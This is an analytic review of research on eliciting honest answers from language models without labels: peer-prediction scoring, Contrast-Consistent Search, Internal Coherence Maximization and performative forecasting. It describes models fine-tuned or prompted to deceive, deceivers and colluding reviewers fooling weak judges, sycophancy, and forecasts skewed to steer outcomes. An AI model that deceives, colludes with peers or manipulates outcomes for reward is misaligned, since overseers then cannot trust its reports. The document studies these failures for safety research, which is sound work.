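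Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a puzzle from a 1982 American college entrance exam, which asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls around a circle of radius 3. Most people say three, as did the exam's setters, but the answer is four. Someone who knows this can often guess that others will say three, but people who say three will not expect the answer four. The answer "four" alone would not help an expert predict "three". The source also has to explain why people make the mistake, and one advantage of scoring whole explanations is that they can include this.

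The probability of a whole text depends on its wording, so a source can gain points by sharing the target's style even if its content is uninformative. The basic algorithm also counts how well an answer predicts itself, which the proof of the first theorem leaves out. In the legal example, self-prediction accounted for 24.3 of the 33.8 points given to a participant called Grace, but removing it would not have changed the ranking.

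### What the two theorems assume

In Theorem 1, each participant has a personal answer, and all participants and experts start with the same probabilities for every combination of personal answers. If everyone else is honest, a participant maximizes its expected score by giving its personal answer. No other equilibrium gives it a higher expected score, although one in which participants consistently relabel the answers can give the same score. This is again because an honest source's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's.

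Models trained on different data will start with different probabilities. Theorem 2 therefore assumes that each agent's starting probabilities are drawn at random from a common population, and it averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. With enough participants and experts, honesty is very likely to come within a small margin of the best strategy. The number of agents required grows slightly faster than the inverse square of that margin, so halving the margin takes more than four times as many.

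The theorem also requires limits on how strongly one answer can predict another and how far agents can disagree about the probability of an answer. Both limits are easy to meet on a multiple-choice question but harder to meet for written answers. If everyone gives each of four options at least a 1 per cent chance, two agents' probabilities for an option differ by at most a factor of 97. With written answers, reading Eve's answer changed the expert's probability for a single text by a factor of about 13 million, and two experts with different training could plausibly disagree by as much. The number of agents needed could then be impractically large.

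### What a frozen expert changes

Both theorems require an expert whose forecasts are honest and match how participants behave. The proof that no dishonest equilibrium gives participants higher scores than the honest one depends on the expert reinterpreting their answers if they start to distort them. Qiu and colleagues could have trained the expert on its own score, but they left it frozen, arguing that weak models tend not to be deceptive. The three examples in its prompt are the only information the expert gets about the participants beyond its training.

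If two models both switch to saying "flaw" every time and an honest expert keeps using its old forecasts, the models receive a higher reward than they would for honest work (0.47 per program instead of 0.19), just as they did with the company's fixed table. This reopens the main loophole of the original scheme.

The three examples may narrow the gap between the expert's forecasts with and without the source's answer. If they lead the expert to forecast "flaw" with probability 0.90 without the answer and 0.95 with it, the source scores only 0.05.

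With a frozen expert, lying can also score higher than honesty when every other participant is honest. Suppose a weak expert overreacts to alarming answers, raising its forecast that the target will say "flaw" from 0.5 to 0.99 when the source says "flaw", but lowering it only to 0.4 when the source says "no flaw". A model that has found a flaw, and expects the target to agree with probability 0.8, then scores −0.24 on average for reporting the flaw and −0.14 for denying it. The theorems do not rule this out, so the case for a frozen expert rests on experiments.

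### Undoing deceptive training

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers so that it would give wrong ones. They then tried to undo the effect without using any correct answers. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subject areas, all rewritten to require free-form replies.

The expert was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth the size of the model being trained. For each question, Qiu and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from a group of participants, which gave them 120,000 pairs. They trained the model on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation*, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Before any of this, the model's accuracy was 50.8 per cent.

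| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after 6,400 steps of recovery | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

The paper's summary slightly overstates the result when it says that training recovered "most" of the loss, and accuracy had almost stopped rising after 3,200 steps. The expert's scores still worked better than those from ordinary model judges, including one with 7 billion parameters. This is impressive because the expert was so small that it could hardly have answered the questions itself.

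The model had known many of the answers before its deceptive training, so training on the peer scores only had to restore them. Training on peer scores had little effect on models that had not been made deceptive. The experiment also applied rather little optimisation pressure, although Qiu and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to it. They ranked a fixed collection of answers before training began, so the model could not search for new answers that the expert would overrate. That kind of search made the proxy reward models of Gao and colleagues fail.

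### Weak experts and strong participants

A developer can also use the scores to find out which models are lying. To test this, Qiu and colleagues prompted some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to write false but extremely convincing answers. They measured how well the scores predicted which copies were honest. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion.

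Peer prediction generally worked better as the expert became smaller relative to the participants, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. A model judge that marked answers from 1 to 10 did worse than random guessing when the deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times its size. Adding participants made the peer scores more reliable, and a group of experts tended to do better than its best member alone.

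Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. A capable juror can predict most of what the defendant will say, so the informant's testimony matters little. A juror who can't do this has to rely on the testimony. An honest informant then greatly improves the juror's predictions and a dishonest one makes them much worse, so the gap between the informants' scores widens.

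A simpler explanation would be that honest answers resemble each other and honest participants were in the majority. Qiu and colleagues tested this with equal numbers of honest and deceptive versions of three models from different families, and saw a similar trend. They saw it again with the model that Wen and colleagues had trained to win over human raters, which gave misleading answers because of its training rather than a prompt.

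Results are less clear when an honest copy is compared directly with a deceptive one. The table gives the share of questions on which the honest copy scored higher, so 50 per cent is the level expected by chance.

| Expert | Mistral-7B participants | Qwen2.5-7B participants | Qwen2.5-1.5B participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 71.7% | 78.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74.4% | 80.3% | 74.3% |
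| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.8% | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70.2% | 44.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.7% | 74.1% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.1% | 67.3% | 67.1% |

The choice of expert seems to matter at least as much as the gap in size between expert and participants, since the figures do not fall steadily down each column. The 3-billion-parameter expert did worse than chance on participants about twice its size, and the best result overall, 80.6 per cent, came from an expert almost five times as large as its participants. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers, which the company could do with its old programs.

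Independent evidence indicates that model judges are easy to fool. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), a judge that had not seen the original news articles gave human-written summaries an average score of 0.12 and summaries containing invented conspiracy theories 0.78. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) found that, among the metrics not based on mutual information, model judges matched human ratings best, but manipulated texts often fooled them. Two scores based on mutual information passed every manipulation test.

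### Whether the score tracks correctness

A sincere answer can be wrong, and the company ultimately wants to know about its code. Qiu and colleagues therefore compared each answer's score with whether the answer was right. The participating models had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Correlation with correctness: peer prediction | Correlation with correctness: model judge |
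|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

If half of the answers are right and scores follow bell-shaped curves, a correlation of 0.19 means that a right answer outscores a wrong one about 61 per cent of the time. With the 7-billion-parameter expert, the figure is 41 per cent, so choosing the higher score would favour wrong answers. A judge of that size picks the right answer about 64 per cent of the time, so a company with a 7-billion-parameter model would do better to have it grade the answers directly.

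Qiu and colleagues reply that a continuous score has a low correlation with a right-or-wrong label even when it separates right from wrong perfectly. The correlation does fall below 1 in that case, but under the same assumptions it would still be about 0.8 for a score with a bell-shaped distribution. The argument also cannot explain a negative correlation.

Qiu and colleagues prefer to average scores and accuracies within each subject area, which raises the overall correlation to 0.50. The correlation is 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suggest that models start with more similar beliefs about scientific subjects.

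These averages don't address the company's question. Models tend to agree on easy subjects, where they are also usually right, so a score based on predictability can be high there even if it doesn't distinguish right from wrong answers to any one question. The averages are more useful for comparing models. For every pair of models that Qiu and colleagues compared, the gap in score tended to be larger in subjects where the gap in accuracy was larger.

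### A dishonest majority

With four Llama-3.1-8B participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but when two or three of the four were deceptive, the deceivers scored higher. This is probably because deceptive answers have enough in common for the expert to use one to predict another.

The much smaller SmolLM-360M did better, favouring honest participants when half were deceptive and giving mixed results when three of the four were. Qiu and colleagues also compared each participant's score with the score it would have received if it had switched between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same. By this measure, which is closer to the incentive a model would face in training, SmolLM-360M favoured honesty overall in every mix of honest and deceptive participants.

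These experiments tested uncoordinated deception, which is milder than collusion. Each deceiver was told separately to be convincing, and the deceivers had no way to agree on a particular falsehood. Models that had all learned to call memory errors harmless would predict each other's answers much better than these deceivers could. The theorems do not protect against participants who deviate together.

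Qiu and colleagues propose large, varied groups of participants, possibly including humans, to make collusion harder. Variety should also help with knowledge that only one participant has, since that participant could not be sure that nobody else shared it. Qiu and colleagues call both remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions". Collusion between models is a practical concern, as *PROVE* (2026) shows. Agents that reviewed each other's work colluded on 65.0 per cent of new task sequences when feedback rewarded unsupported approval. Further training cut this to 1.0 per cent.

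### Two methods without a separate expert

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses Kong's determinant score, which needs no forecasts. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets each model act as its own forecaster. The table compares these methods with Qiu and colleagues' expert scoring.

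| | Expert scoring | Peer Elicitation Games | Peer-Predictive Self-Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score for | Helping an expert predict other answers | Verdicts that correlate with other models' verdicts | Making the last model's answer more probable |
| What training changes | The model's settings | Only the probability of each verdict | The model's settings |
| Guarantee for honesty | Best equilibrium, if the expert is accurate and beliefs are shared | Dominant strategy, though relabelling can tie | None |
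| Main result | Regained 50 to 60 per cent of lost accuracy | About 9 to 11 points on two exams | 2 to 4 points on mathematics |

In a Peer Elicitation Game, one model answers questions and three others, the discriminators, judge whether each answer is correct. The game rewards the discriminators by the determinant formula over batches of eight questions. An algorithm then adjusts each discriminator's probability of saying "correct" to raise its reward, and repeats this ten times. The final answer depends on the discriminators' majority vote.

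Majority-vote accuracy reached 87.0 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 78.0 per cent for the best alternative method. On MMLU, a broad academic exam, it reached 70.7 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent. On GPQA, a much harder science test with four options per question, it rose from 18.1 to 22.5 per cent, still below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

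The gains in accuracy do not show that the discriminators became more honest. On ARC-Challenge, two of them started at 57 and 60 per cent and the third at 83, and all three finished between 85 and 86. The weaker two must have changed many of their verdicts, apparently to match their peers'. A discriminator becomes more useful to the company, but not more honest, when it replaces its own judgement with a better-informed peer's.

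Chen and colleagues prove that the discriminators' average reward approaches that of the best fixed strategy and that their strategies converge on a single honest equilibrium. The proofs assume that each discriminator starts near honest reporting and stays there. Without that restriction, the equilibrium could not be unique, because Kong's score gives the same reward for reversing every verdict as for reporting honestly.

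They also assume that the discriminators' errors are independent given the truth, because the models run separately. But running models separately does not remove what they learned in common. One of the three discriminators is the same Qwen model that writes the answers, and another derives from the Qwen family.

Peer-Predictive Self-Training has several models answer a question in turn, each seeing the answers before its own. The last answer serves as the reference, on the theory that it draws on all the others. Each earlier model gets a score, r, for how much its own answer raises the probability it gives to the reference. It then trains on its own answer with weight

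1 / (1 + exp(r/3)),

which is 0.5 when r is 0, 0.27 when r is 3 and 0.73 when r is −3.

A low score therefore leads to more training, which Feng and colleagues describe as a stronger correction. But the model trains on the answer it has just given, so the formula most strongly reinforces the answers that fit the reference least. The effect of the weights is unclear because none of the reported comparisons equalizes or reverses them while keeping the sequential answers.

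The method improved three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. For every combination of model and problem set, it also did better than both training on majority answers and ordinary self-training, in which a model trains on its own answers. The margin over self-training ranged from 0.2 to 7 points. The models trained on the test questions, without the answers. Gains levelled off over repeated rounds.

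Feng and colleagues' convergence theorem applies to equations they chose to represent the training, not to the training algorithm itself. The equations assume that the reference can only get better and that models move towards it. Taken literally, they imply that all the models eventually reach perfect accuracy, but the models' accuracy levelled off below that. The equations also do not allow for a mistake that every model shares.

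### Copies of one model as peers

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, applied Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum to many answers from a single model. They aimed to stop the model from agreeing with users who were wrong. For each true-or-false question, the model received the user's opinion and produced a group of replies, each containing an answer and a forecast of the group's answers. Reinforcement learning then used Prelec's score as the reward.

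The share of answers that the model changed under pressure from the user fell from 23 to 4 per cent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. Two methods that train on correct answers achieved comparable results with much less computation. The improvement disappeared when Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded answers that were more common than forecast but did not reward the forecasts themselves.

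Mytsyk and colleagues also tried three other peer prediction schemes, and the results cast doubt on how much the theory explains. All four schemes make honesty an equilibrium. A randomised version of the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum also makes it one of the highest-reward equilibria, yet it did not reduce sycophancy. Peer Truth Serum lacks that guarantee but did reduce it. The two successful schemes both reward an answer more when it is rarer, and Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this produces the effect. They do not claim to have established this, since they tested only four schemes on one set of questions.

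Using copies of one model largely solves the problem of different starting beliefs, but the copies also share every blind spot. Mytsyk and colleagues state that their scheme elicits the model's own belief, not the correct answer. Such training might stop the company's model from calling a program clean because a customer insists it is, but it would not correct the model's mistaken beliefs.

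## Internal consistency as a substitute for labels

Peer prediction compares answers from several respondents, but the company could instead compare one model's answers with each other. "This program has a flaw" and "this program has no flaw" cannot both be true, and if an unchecked array access is a flaw in one program, it is probably a flaw in a similar one. Careless or invented answers often contradict each other, which true answers never do. The company could search for the set of answers that is most coherent according to the model and use those answers as labels. Researchers call this *unsupervised elicitation*, because it draws out a model's judgements without external labels.

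### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea in this form. Its method, *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), reads the model's internal activations and ignores its output.

For each yes-or-no question, CCS feeds the model two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the answer word alone no longer separates the two groups. A simple linear readout, called a probe, then turns each text's activations into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training leaves the model alone and adjusts only the probe, to minimise the average of

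(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would achieve that, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01. But 0.1 and 0.9 have the same loss, so the formula does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever reading was more accurate. Choosing that reading requires some correct answers, though they also describe a way to choose without labels.

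Averaged over ten sets of questions and five models that are now long obsolete, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS stayed above 82 per cent. This suggests that the model still had the knowledge when its output was false, but correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the prompt may simply have confused it.

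The method depends on the claim that few features inside a model other than truth would pass its consistency test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of the questions passes it. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for programs whose names begin with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, and the reverse for all others.

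The theorem shows that such probes could exist, not that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and used CCS to find out which reviews were positive. Accuracy fell to 50 per cent, or chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, whom it described as an expert, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. (They may only have detected whether her word matched the answer word.)

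The consistency requirement also seems to contribute little. Burns and colleagues got 70.1 per cent accuracy without it, using standard principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the paired activations differed most.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, demand more than agreement between a statement and its negation. Their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization* or ICM, looks for labels that a pretrained model could predict from one another. It gives a set of labels the score

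α × (sum of log P(label | its question and all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions).

The first part is *mutual predictability*. The algorithm hides one label, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every example. The score is high if the labels follow a single pattern that the model recognises. The second part is *logical consistency*, which uses very simple rules. For example, two different answers to a sum cannot both be right, and A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. The weight α usually starts at 50.

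Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are sixteen ways to label these statements true or false, but only four avoid contradiction, because exactly one statement in each pair can be true. The model's concept of harmlessness links the second statement with the fourth, so labelling both true makes each label easy to predict. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the score works. The table counts each contradictory pair twice, as the formula does.

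| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Contradictory pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.6 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.3 | 0 | −241 |
| All true | 0.95 | 2 | −14 |

The sensible labels beat the other consistent ones. But labelling everything "true" scores higher still, since a model that has seen three "true" labels readily predicts a fourth, and the contradictions cost only 4 points. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone did leave many contradictions, so the search also removes them directly:

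1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, favouring those with a logical link to an example that already has a label.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the others.
4. If this causes a contradiction, compare the consistent ways to relabel the pair and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on.

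The search can return to examples it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately. After the search, the model trains on the final labels.

### What ICM achieved

The table compares Llama 3.1 models trained or prompted with labels from different sources. For Alpaca, a set of paired chat replies, one human rater per pair provided the comparison labels, and a majority vote of four raters decided the test answers.

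| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not tested |

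The blog task is closest to the company's problem because people are bad at it. Human judges were right only 60 per cent of the time, so their labels would have been a worse guide than what the model had already learned. Wen and colleagues also made a set of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had errors placed at random, and these worked clearly worse. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better.

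The original version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* then applied ICM to chat assistants. ICM labelled about 6,000 comparisons from the data used to train Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A first reward model was trained on these and labelled the rest of some 400,000 comparisons, on which the final reward model was trained. The final model scored 75.0 per cent on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 72.2 per cent for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. An assistant trained from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model with the unsupervised reward model won 60 per cent of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had far more training, won 92 per cent against the same human-supervised assistant.

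The revised paper replaces this experiment with one on Claude 4 Sonnet, in which the unsupervised assistant only matched its human-supervised counterpart on average. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. In both experiments another reward model, Anthropic's usual grader, judged the replies, so the scores measure how highly that model rated them, not whether they were truthful.

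### How much of the method is needed

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that methods using much less compute perform nearly as well as ICM. On Alpaca, a model shown one example with a random label scored within a percentage point of a model shown many correctly labelled examples, apparently because the one example made the task clear. On both Alpaca and GSM8K, training the model on its own first guesses, with contradictions removed, worked nearly as well as training it on correct labels. *Bootstrapping*, which uses the model's guesses as examples for a second round of guesses, also worked well.

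The correct-label comparisons in the headline results used fewer than 3,000 labels. With over ten times as many, accuracy on GSM8K and Alpaca rose by about another 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods improved much less or not at all with more data, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test whether ICM would do better than these methods with more data.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the official code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to 46 before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A developer without correct labels would not know when to stop the search. Leakage may partly explain the TruthfulQA result, because the consistency rule for that dataset used the correct answers to decide which responses must share a label. If several cities were all wrong answers to one question, the rule effectively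 required the model to label them all right or all wrong, so one obvious error revealed that the others were wrong too.

### Coherent but irrelevant

Mutual predictability rules out labels that follow no pattern, but an irrelevant pattern can be just as easy to predict as the truth. Wen and colleagues illustrate part of this problem with a deliberately unfair test, using pairs of poems in which the "better" one always mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favoured mentioning the sun. ICM finds the pattern in the data that is most prominent to the model, and it succeeds if that pattern is the concept the developer wants.

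The opposite case is more dangerous, because a salient concept can displace the truth without anyone noticing. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests avoided this problem. Those tests mostly used data in which truth was the most salient feature, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lacked one of these properties.

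They tested prompting methods, including bootstrapping, and probes, including CCS and PCA, on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They also tested *easy-to-hard generalisation* by training a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applying it to the harder task. They left out ICM because bootstrapping gives labels of similar accuracy with much less computation. The researchers used correct answers to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", which gave these probes some advantage.

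#### Features more salient than truth

In one test, a model had to judge which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct after reading that a professor had reached one of the answers. The professor was right half the time. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2, presumably because those features are less prominent to the model.

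Another test used politicians' statements from a fact-checking site. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but every method except a combination of many PCA probes gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When Canavan and colleagues asked which online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. Stating the question clearly therefore did not ensure that a method answered it.

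How tidy the code looks is a similar feature in the company's data. A model can easily detect tidiness, which gives some evidence of whether the code has flaws, but tidy code can still contain a memory error.

#### Training sets with few bad examples

Most programs that the company checks may be clean, which creates a problem for CCS. If every program in the training set is clean, the "No" text is always the true one, so subtracting each group's average should remove the information about truth along with the information about the answer word.

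The results on mathematics only partly confirm this. CCS and PCA did much worse when every training solution was right, but at least as well as usual when every one was wrong, which surprised Canavan and colleagues.

The more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. Performance was already poor when the training set had equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences. A later summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, attributes this partly to salient features such as the length of the answer.

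#### Questions without an answer

The last test mixed mathematics with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to right and wrong solutions and middling scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. A share of 50 per cent means the scores are about as extreme for politics as for mathematics, and a share near 100 per cent is ideal.

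Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60 per cent, although some separated right from wrong solutions well. At 60 per cent, the political scores vary two thirds as much as the mathematical ones if both groups have the same average. Bootstrapping ended up marking the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics.

### Ensembles and easy questions

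Canavan and colleagues tested two possible remedies. *Ensembling* combines 128 or 256 probes, hoping that some of them track truth even if the most prominent one does not. One version adds probes one at a time and reverses a probe's vote unless it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples. This helps only if the probes tend to track truth overall. If most of them track political leaning instead, the ensemble will too.

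The other remedy adds easy labelled questions. One version trains a probe on the CCS loss for the hard task and on correct labels for the easy number comparisons. Another combines probes in an ensemble and gives most weight to those that do best on the comparisons. A probe that ranks 90 per cent of easy pairs correctly gets about 55 times the weight of one that performs at chance.

Both remedies helped in some cases, but not reliably. Ensembles of PCA probes did not track political leaning in the fact-checking test, but they did track toxicity in the comments test. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, the PCA ensemble weighted by the easy questions was worse at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones.

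Training on easy questions alone clearly worked in one case. With the larger Llama model, the number-comparison probe scored 0.87 on the malicious commands, the best result on the unbalanced sets, because it never used the unbalanced data. With the smaller model, it scored only 0.67, whereas CCS scored 0.75 when its training set was balanced. The easy-to-hard probe also followed political leaning instead of accuracy and was overconfident about value judgements.

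These results weaken the company's plan to train on short programs and hope for honest answers about long ones. Learning which of two numbers is larger does not teach a probe to ignore a professor's opinion or a politician's party, because neither appears in the easy questions. But going from numbers to computer commands is a much larger step than going from short programs to long ones. Canavan and colleagues also did not test training the whole model or the methods for learning from a weak teacher, so better transfer is still possible.

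The company might never find out that its method had failed, because it has no correct answers to test the method against. Canavan and colleagues call such failures "silent".

### No penalty for a consistent falsehood

ICM scores labels against each other, so it has neither the outcome that a proper scoring rule relies on nor the equilibrium argument behind peer prediction. If all the labels change together to fit another pattern, the score might not fall.

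Suppose the model assigns probability 0.8 to each program's true label, flawed or not flawed, when given the correct labels for the others. It assigns probability 0.95 to the label the company's reviewer would give, because the reviewer follows a few simple rules. For 1,000 programs, the mutual predictability is −223 for the true labels and −51 for the reviewer's labels. ICM would favour the reviewer's labels, even though no reviewer took part.

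ICM searches through the judgements of a pretrained model that receives no reward for them, so the model has no incentive to lie strategically. But the search can still produce an evaluation simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in methods that come after CCS. A model predicts internet text better if it represents what political groups, followers of superstitions and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs is consistent enough to pass most consistency tests. Farquhar and colleagues doubt the alternative view that a model holds only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list in full to pick out the model's own beliefs.

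### The case for coherence

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed defence. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model assigns to all of them together, predicting each answer from those before it. (ICM, a closely related method, predicts each answer from all the others.) A set of answers with probability P takes −log₂ P bits to describe, so the most coherent set also has the shortest description. Statisticians have long favoured short descriptions to keep a flexible model from fitting noise.

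In their main theorem, the developer has N correct labels and picks the answers with the highest accuracy on them minus the penalty

√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N),

where L is the length of the description in bits and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. They prove that the best worst-case guarantee of this kind comes from measuring L with the probability distribution closest to the one that produced the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest distribution anyone can obtain. On this account the supervision was in the pretraining data all along, and coherence only extracts it.

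The guarantee is informative only with a fair number of labels. If the model gives each of 1,000 answers a probability of 0.9, the description takes 152 bits. With δ at 0.05 and 100 correct labels, the penalty is 1.24, which exceeds the whole range of accuracy from 0 to 1. With 1,000 labels, the penalty is 0.39. Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture rather than a theorem for the case with no labels.

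Their theory also implies, as the critics argue, that coherence fails when the pretrained model is a poor guide to the truth. Wen and colleagues accept a related limit on ICM, which supplies only the labels. They expect people to keep writing the principles a model should follow and checking that it interprets them as intended.

The company could have specialists audit a few programs with memory errors to see whether ICM had identified the actual flaws or only what a reviewer would say about them.

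## When answers change outcomes, decisions or prizes

A company can get dishonest answers even if it eventually learns the truth about every program. If the model's answers influence events, guide the company's choices or win the model a prize, a false answer can earn the model more reward than a truthful one, even under a proper scoring rule.

### Forecasts that influence the event

If the company publishes the model's forecasts of whether an attacker will break into each program within a year, attackers may read them and concentrate on the programs that look vulnerable. Suppose that after a forecast of r, the probability of a break-in is 0.2 + 0.4r. A forecast of 1/3 then makes itself true, and no other forecast does. The expected Brier loss, however, is

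(0.2 + 0.4r)(1 − r)² + (0.8 − 0.4r)r² = 0.2 + 0.2r²,

which is lowest at r = 0. The model does best to rule out a break-in, although the probability is then 0.2. This error costs it 0.04, but a break-in is also easier to predict at 0.2 than at 1/3, which saves it 0.06.

In this case the false forecast happens to reduce break-ins. If the probability of a break-in were 0.4 + 0.4r, the self-fulfilling forecast would be 2/3, but the highest-scoring forecast would be 1, which would raise the real probability to 0.8. The Brier rule rewards the model for making the world more predictable, whether or not that makes it safer.

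Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that such errors are normal. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, a best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 almost never equals the probability that results from it. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier rule, the error is at most half the strength of the influence. The strength is 0.4 here, so 0.2 is the largest possible error. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen influence, the average distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

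Some questions have several self-fulfilling forecasts. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be accurate if published. The 10 and 90 per cent forecasts have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, so the score does not favour the one under which the bank probably survives.

A different scoring rule can help with yes-or-no questions. Let f(r) be the probability that results from a forecast of r, let α be the strength of the influence, and let G be the convex curve behind the rule. A best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

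r − f(r) = α · G′(r)/G″(r).

The error is therefore small wherever the curve bends sharply compared with its slope, as an exponential curve does everywhere. If G′(r) is exp(40r), the best forecast in the break-in example is 0.35, and the true probability is 0.34. But the same small misreport then lowers the model's expected score nearly 800 times as much near 2/3 as near 1/2, so a model trained this way may learn little about probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees a small error is similarly lopsided. The developer also needs to know a limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error as small as the developer likes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, offers another simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome,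 in a theoretical setting that also includes audits.

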